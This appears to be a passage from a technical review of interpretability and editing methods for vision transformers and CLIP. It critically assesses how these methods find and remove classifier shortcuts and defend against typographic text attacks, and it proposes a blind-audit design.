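Many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti on them, so a classifier can learn to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested whether this shortcut and six others show up in its circuits, all in classes where Neuhaus and colleagues had reported a shortcut in 2023. For each class, the researchers traced one image containing the suspicious cue and kept three features per layer. In all seven circuits, they found a feature for the cue and then ablated only that feature.

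| Class | Feature removed |
|---|---|
| Freight car | Graffiti |
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder |
| Koala | Eucalyptus |
| Fireboat | Water jet |
| Hard disc | Label |
| Gondola | Houses or river |
| Racket | Tennis court or player |

To measure how much the model relied on each cue, they compared images of the class with images that contain only the cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. Their measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher class score than a random image of the cue alone. Suppose three images of freight cars score 12, 10 and 7, and three images of graffiti alone score 8, 5 and 4. The model ranks one of the nine possible pairs wrongly (7 against 8), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

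Removing the seven features raised the mean AUC from 0.854 to 0.904. The share of pairs that the model ranked wrongly fell by about a third, from 14.6% to 9.6%. SpuFix, a method by Neuhaus and colleagues that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. Coming this close with one feature from one photograph is impressive. The improvement also gives some support to the features' names, because the test used new images chosen for the cue.

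Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848, but overall accuracy is a poor check for side effects. The validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so the seven edited classes make up only 0.7% of it, and a drop of ten percentage points in their accuracy would lower the overall figure by just 0.07 points. Separate figures for the edited classes would be more informative, especially for freight cars with graffiti, which the model may have recognised partly through the graffiti.

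The published results also lack a control that removes a different feature. The freight car circuit contains features for containers and wheels in the same layer as graffiti, and all three feed a "freight car" feature in the next layer. Removing "wheel" would be a good comparison because that feature is also active on the image and supports the class. Its removal should lower the AUC, since wheels help to distinguish a freight car from a painted wall. If the AUC rose instead, the improvement from removing "graffiti" would have little to do with graffiti.

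The experiment was an easy test of whether an auditor could discover a shortcut, because the researchers already knew that each class had one and what it was. An auditor without that knowledge would see "graffiti", "container" and "wheel" and have to decide which of them the model shouldn't rely on. That can be hard even when the names are correct, since most hard discs do have a label and fireboats are built to spray water. The AUC test offers a practical criterion, since a cue is harmful if the model gives a high class score to images that contain only that cue.

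Seven classes are also too few to estimate how many shortcuts the method misses. Even if the researchers had chosen the classes at random and hadn't known what to look for, finding seven out of seven would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the method missing about a third of all shortcuts.

### Looking for shortcuts in the weights

Chen and colleagues tried to find shortcuts without knowing them in advance. They start from the concept with the most influence on a class's logit. For every earlier concept, they then look up its weight to that target in the global concept circuit, and count how often the two are active on the same image of the class. To reduce the bias of any single collection, they combine images from ImageNet and two other datasets, LVIS and Visual Genome. The two numbers sort the concepts into types:

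| | Rarely active together | Often active together |
|---|---|---|
| Large weight | Shortcut | Causal concept |
| Small weight | (no name) | Concept that doesn't distinguish the class |

The idea is that a model shouldn't depend heavily on something that most pictures of the class don't contain. On a supervised ViT-B/16, this criterion identified "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, which both match earlier findings by Neuhaus and colleagues. The paper gives only these two examples and doesn't report how many other concepts met the criterion or how many of those were real shortcuts.

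The rule can't distinguish a shortcut from a genuine part that is rarely visible. Webbed feet are excellent evidence of a waterbird, but they are under water in most photographs of swimming birds. If "webbed feet" has a large weight and is active in only 10% of the images, it counts as a shortcut. The opposite mistake, treating a shortcut as a causal concept, is more dangerous. On the Waterbirds training images, "water" would often be active together with "waterbird", so it would count as causal. Chen and colleagues define a shortcut by how rarely it occurs with the class in an unbiased environment, so the rule needs images from one. Combining three collections of photographs doesn't guarantee unbiased images, because photographs of gulls tend to show the sea in any collection.

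Choosing which weight to use is also difficult. The edges of the global circuit are already multiplied by co-activation, so a concept that is rarely active with the target tends to have a light edge. If the rule uses raw weights instead, it selects the pairs that the co-activation factor is meant to filter out. The large raw weight from "brick wall" to "seabird" in the earlier example could mean that brick walls are a shortcut to "seabird" or that two unrelated directions happen to overlap. To find out, an auditor would have to ablate "brick wall" on images where it is active and measure the change in "seabird".

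The rule is therefore most useful for listing candidates. Someone still has to look at images to name the concepts, and the AUC test could then show which ones mislead the model.

### Waterbirds on land

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues removed a known shortcut from a Waterbirds classifier, which was a single linear layer on top of CLIP ViT-B/32. They extracted one concept circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They reasoned that concepts in both circuits help identify birds, while concepts in only one describe the background. For example, if the water circuit contained "beak", "wing" and "waves", and the land circuit contained "beak", "wing" and "bamboo", the method would replace the activations of "waves" and "bamboo" with their means.

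They compared this with the same procedure on two kinds of SAE and with SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues that rewrites CLIP's final output as a sparse mix of named concepts. With SpLiCE, a person chooses which concepts to remove, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| What the edit removes | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | 48 |
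| Land concepts chosen by hand (SpLiCE) | 97 | 60 |
| Concepts from an ordinary SAE | 99 | 53 |
| Concepts from a BatchTopK SAE | 97 | 56 |
| Random active concepts | 100 | 22 |
| Concepts from the cross-layer transcoder | 95 | 71 |

The random control is demanding because Chen and colleagues drew the same number of concepts from the highly active ones. Removing them lowered accuracy on waterbirds from 48% to 22%, so the improvement to 71% isn't a general effect of removing active concepts.

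However, the control also shows that an edit can shift the classifier towards one answer. After the random removal, it got every landbird on land right and far more waterbirds wrong, as it would if it simply answered "landbird" more often. The successful edit may partly have shifted it the other way. Adding a constant to every "waterbird" score would also improve accuracy on waterbirds on land, while getting a few more landbirds wrong. The paper doesn't report results for birds on water, which could rule this out. Accuracy on landbirds on water should rise if the edit removed the classifier's reliance on the background, but fall if it only made "waterbird" a more common answer, in which case they could even become the new worst group.

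The selection method could also remove concepts that describe the birds, because the training set matches birds so closely to backgrounds that the two sets of images differ in both. If there were equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of the images with water would show a waterbird. A concept such as "webbed feet" could then appear only in the water circuit, and the method would remove it along with "waves". The results suggest that enough information about the birds survived, but matching the species across the two backgrounds would separate bird concepts from background concepts more cleanly.

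This method doesn't require named concepts, but someone has to sort the training images by background, so the auditor needs to know the shortcut beforehand, as with SpLiCE. For comparison, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pre-trained a model on synthetic data to ignore backgrounds. The model reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds and 91.9% on a version in which every training bird had the expected background. Developers who can retrain a model should probably use this approach, but it isn't available to an auditor who can only edit an existing one.

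### ViSAE's larger gain

Li and colleagues report a much bigger improvement on Waterbirds. According to their abstract, editing concepts with ViSAE increased worst-group accuracy by 48.2% and outperformed existing methods by 23.8%. The abstract doesn't give the starting accuracy or the protocol, or specify whether these are percentage points. The benchmark site Wizwand lists their method at 98.5%. If that figure is right and the gain is in percentage points, the model started at 50.3%, close to the 48% in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If the gain is relative, it started at about 66%.

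The results wouldn't be comparable even with a similar starting point. The worst group in Li and colleagues' presentation is waterbirds on land, and a classifier that always answered "waterbird" would score 100% on that group. Without accuracies for the other three groups, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from ignoring the background. Wizwand also lists a worst-group accuracy of 24.6% for a method by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), who suppress SAE features in CLIP. That is half of what Chen and colleagues measured without any edit, so the listed figures may come from different set-ups. The transcoder study doesn't include ViSAE in its comparison, although several researchers worked on both.

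In one published example, the model labelled a waterbird on land as a landbird with 54% confidence. The four strongest concepts were "bird" (7.09), "water" (3.90), "tree" (2.53) and "rock" (2.46). When Li and colleagues set "tree" and "rock" to zero, the prediction changed to "waterbird" with 89% confidence. When they raised both to 5, the model predicted "landbird" with 94% confidence. So these two concepts affect the prediction in the expected direction.

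But "water" remained at 3.90 throughout. The picture may have included a pond, or CLIP may associate this kind of bird with water. Either way, the corrected prediction may depend on "water", in which case the edit removed the misleading part of the shortcut and kept the part that happened to help. Setting "water" to zero as well would test this. If the prediction then changed back to "landbird", the model would still be relying on evidence about the surroundings rather than the bird.

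### Sorting the mistakes in 38 classes

ViSAE can also compare many images at once. Li and colleagues analysed 1,900 images from 38 classes that a model often misclassifies, and looked for concepts that differ between correct and incorrect predictions. For canoes that the model labelled "paddle", the concepts included "holding", "people", "mountain", "water" and "shade". For parallel bars that the model labelled "high bar", they included "gymnast", "flying" and "downward".

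They sorted the failures into seven types:

- confusing a part with the whole
- missing a key concept
- spurious co-occurrence
- misleading motion
- age bias
- background shortcuts
- colour bias

The seven shares range from 5.3% to 23.7%. All are multiples of 1/38, which suggests that they count classes instead of images. The most common type would then cover nine classes and the rarest two. Assigning one type to a whole class could hide other causes of failure within it. If 30 canoe photographs fail because a paddle is prominent and 20 because of the mountains, the class still counts only once, under one type.

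This kind of summary helps decide what to investigate and is much faster than reading 1,900 separate traces, but it doesn't establish causes. Photographs of people holding paddles differ from photographs of empty canoes in many ways, and "holding" may only describe the difference. To show that the concept contributes to the mistake, one would have to remove it and check whether the model predicts "canoe" again. Some of the failures may also reflect debatable labels, because a photograph of someone paddling a canoe contains both objects.

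### Misleading text in images

CLIP's training on captions makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word on a picture to change the prediction. For example, CLIP may classify a photograph of a dog as an orange if "orange" is written on it. Żukowska and colleagues used their edge circuits to defend an open version of CLIP against such attacks. They tried 29 words and selected 13 that often fooled the model. For each, they traced a circuit using pairs of images that differed only in the text.

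For every component in the circuit, they calculated the average difference $v$ between its normalised activations with and without the text. When the model runs on a new image, they remove part of each activation $h$ that points in this direction:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,\max(0,c)\,v,\qquad c=\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. If $v=(2,0)$ and $h=(3,4)$, then $c=1.5$. With $\alpha=1$, the activation becomes $(0,4)$, and with $\alpha=0.5$ it becomes $(1.5,4)$. Activations that point away from the text direction stay the same. The edit removes less than ablating the component would, because it leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

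The table shows the results on ImageNet photographs, in per cent, before and after the edit.

| Text on the image | Attack success | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The low success rates are partly due to how the researchers set $\alpha$, since they report the strength at which attacks succeeded 90% less often. At that strength, the defences against large and small text lowered accuracy on photographs without text by little more than one percentage point, but the defence against border text lowered it by seven. The defences also restored only part of the accuracy lost to the attacks, about two-thirds for large and small text and just under half for border text. Many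 images therefore still got a wrong label, though no longer the attacker's.

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same number of edges outside the circuit. The attacks remained about as successful until the edit was so strong that the model's accuracy collapsed. In some settings they became more successful. This is good evidence that the circuits contain components that carry the text's influence. Circuits that included only connections into the early layers also worked, so the written word seems to affect the computation early on.

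In a second experiment, the model had to find the right caption for a photograph among captions that included altered ones with words such as weapon names. Żukowska and colleagues took circuits for three weapon classes and suppressed the corresponding directions in the image encoder. At a strength of 0.4, these were the rates at which the model retrieved an altered caption for a harmless photograph, in per cent:

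| Circuit | No edit | Circuit edges | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 11.68 | 5.15 | 9.09 |
| Revolver | 11.68 | 5.69 | 9.23 |
| Rifle | 11.68 | 4.86 | 8.79 |

The random edges, which were not selected for any connection with weapons, produced about 40% of the reduction. They also slightly increased the share of photographs whose correct caption ranked first, from 40.4% to between 41.5% and 42.0%. If only the edited and unedited models had been compared, the whole effect would have been attributed to the circuit. The circuit edges still did clearly better, with small variation across three runs, so the circuits are informative but less decisive than the drop from 11.7% to 5% suggests.

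### Does a successful edit confirm the trace?

Żukowska and colleagues regard the predictable effects of steering as causal validation of their circuits. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* similarly compares suppressing a feature to a knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene to test what it does, and contrasts this with heatmaps, which offer no natural test of this kind. The comparison is apt, and it extends to what such experiments leave open. Disabling a gene can show that a mouse needs it for dark fur without revealing the chemical steps between the gene and the fur.

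A trace describes the steps by which a concept affects a prediction. Suppose it shows "water" feeding "seabird", which feeds "waterbird", and removing "water" lowers the "waterbird" logit from 12 to 8. This confirms that "water" affects the prediction, but not that it does so through "seabird". The result would be the same if "water" instead reached the logit through a feature for beaches, or through an attention head that isn't in the graph.

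One way to test the path is to remove "water" while holding "seabird" at its original value. If the trace is right and "seabird" is the only route, the logit should stay at 12. If it falls to 8, "water" affects the logit by another route. None of the debiasing experiments on vision transformers described above included this test, even though it needs only one more run per image.

Successful edits are weaker evidence for a trace because other methods can achieve them without one. *No Training Wheels* (2025) calculates the average difference in activations between the majority and minority groups within a class and subtracts it from the residual stream. This improves accuracy on the minority group without identifying any concept or circuit. The method requires knowing which images belong to which group, but so does the transcoder experiment on Waterbirds, at least for the backgrounds. SpuFix,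 which uses statistics from the training images, did slightly better than the features from the freight car experiment.

Suppose an auditor gives a trace a 50% chance of being right, and expects an edit based on it to succeed 90% of the time if the trace is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. A successful edit then raises the probability that the trace is right only to $0.45/(0.45+0.30)=60\%$. If edits based on wrong traces succeeded only 10% of the time, the same success would raise it to 90%. Good controls matter because they show how often an edit would succeed even if the trace were wrong. The comparison with edges outside the circuit in the text experiment is therefore quite strong evidence that the circuit contains the right components. The freight car result is weaker evidence because it has no such comparison.

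A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Joseph and colleagues found that only 10 to 15% of the neurons and SAE features in CLIP's vision transformer are steerable. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar results from language models, where features that respond strongly to a recognisable concept may fail to control it. If removing the "water" feature changes nothing, the model may be ignoring the water or storing the same information in other features. Ding and colleagues built *Concept-SAE* because they consider the features of standard SAEs too ambiguous and ungrounded for causal experiments like this.

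Much of this is unimportant to someone who only wants to repair a classifier. If removing a feature makes the model more accurate on every relevant group, the repair works even if the traced path is wrong. An auditor who signs off on the model's reasoning needs more evidence, because the model's prediction for the next image may depend on a path that the edit didn't affect.

A repair can also leave other shortcuts in place. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticises the common assumption that a dataset contains only one shortcut, and notes that Waterbirds tests only the background. Once a freight car classifier no longer relies on graffiti, it might depend more on railway tracks, since fewer cues are left to decide the prediction. Testing the edited model only on graffiti wouldn't reveal this.

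### What a blind audit would need

In all these experiments, the researchers either knew the shortcut in advance or compared their findings with a published list. None hid a planted shortcut from the person reading the trace, and none used medical images, where a missed shortcut could harm patients. According to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, models that diagnose COVID got much worse when researchers removed shortcuts such as hospital tags from the images.

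A blind test would be fairly simple to set up. One team could train 40 vision transformers on X-rays, 20 of them with a planted shortcut. Some shortcuts should be small and distinct, like a tag, and others diffuse, like a slight blur, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps failed most clearly on blurred backgrounds. The team would then add each cue to new images to confirm which models had learned it. A second team would look for shortcuts using the models and their traces, without knowing how many models had one or what kind. A third team could do the same audit with heatmaps and ordinary test images instead of traces, to show what the traces contribute.

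The result should include both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. If the auditors detect 18 of the 20 shortcuts and wrongly flag 4 of the 20 clean models, they miss 10% of shortcuts and raise false alarms on 20% of clean models. How useful this is depends on how common shortcuts are. If 50 of 1,000 models in use had one, the auditors would catch 45 of them but also flag 190 clean models, so only 19% of their alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable for a first screening if there is a quick follow-up test, such as adding the suspected cue to new images, but it wouldn't justify withdrawing a model based on its trace alone.

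Researchers who train robust classifiers already report recall and precision for a related task. *Project Probe Aggregate* (2025) uses a deliberately biased model to find training images from the worst-performing Waterbirds group. It found 80.4% of them, and 44.3% of the images it selected belonged to that group. An earlier method, Just Train Twice, found almost as many (78.6%), but only 24.1% of the images it selected belonged to the group. Either measure alone would give a misleading comparison, and the tracing studies report neither for the shortcuts they find.

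The audit should also score the labels separately. An auditor might correctly flag a feature but label it "bone density" when it responds to the tag, and someone acting on that report would then look for the wrong problem. The first team knows what it planted, so it can check the label as well as the flag. It can also test whether the feature is active on new images with the tag and inactive on images without it.

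Another gap is that the shortcut experiments with traces used models about the size of ViT-B. A ViT-L has 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, which would increase the number of edges in Żukowska and colleagues' graph from 2,041 to 10,225, and each edge would take longer to test because the model is larger. A cross-layer transcoder would need 300 decoder matrices instead of 78. Error rates from a blind test on ViT-B might not hold for ViT-L, which has more components that could provide a second route for the same shortcut.
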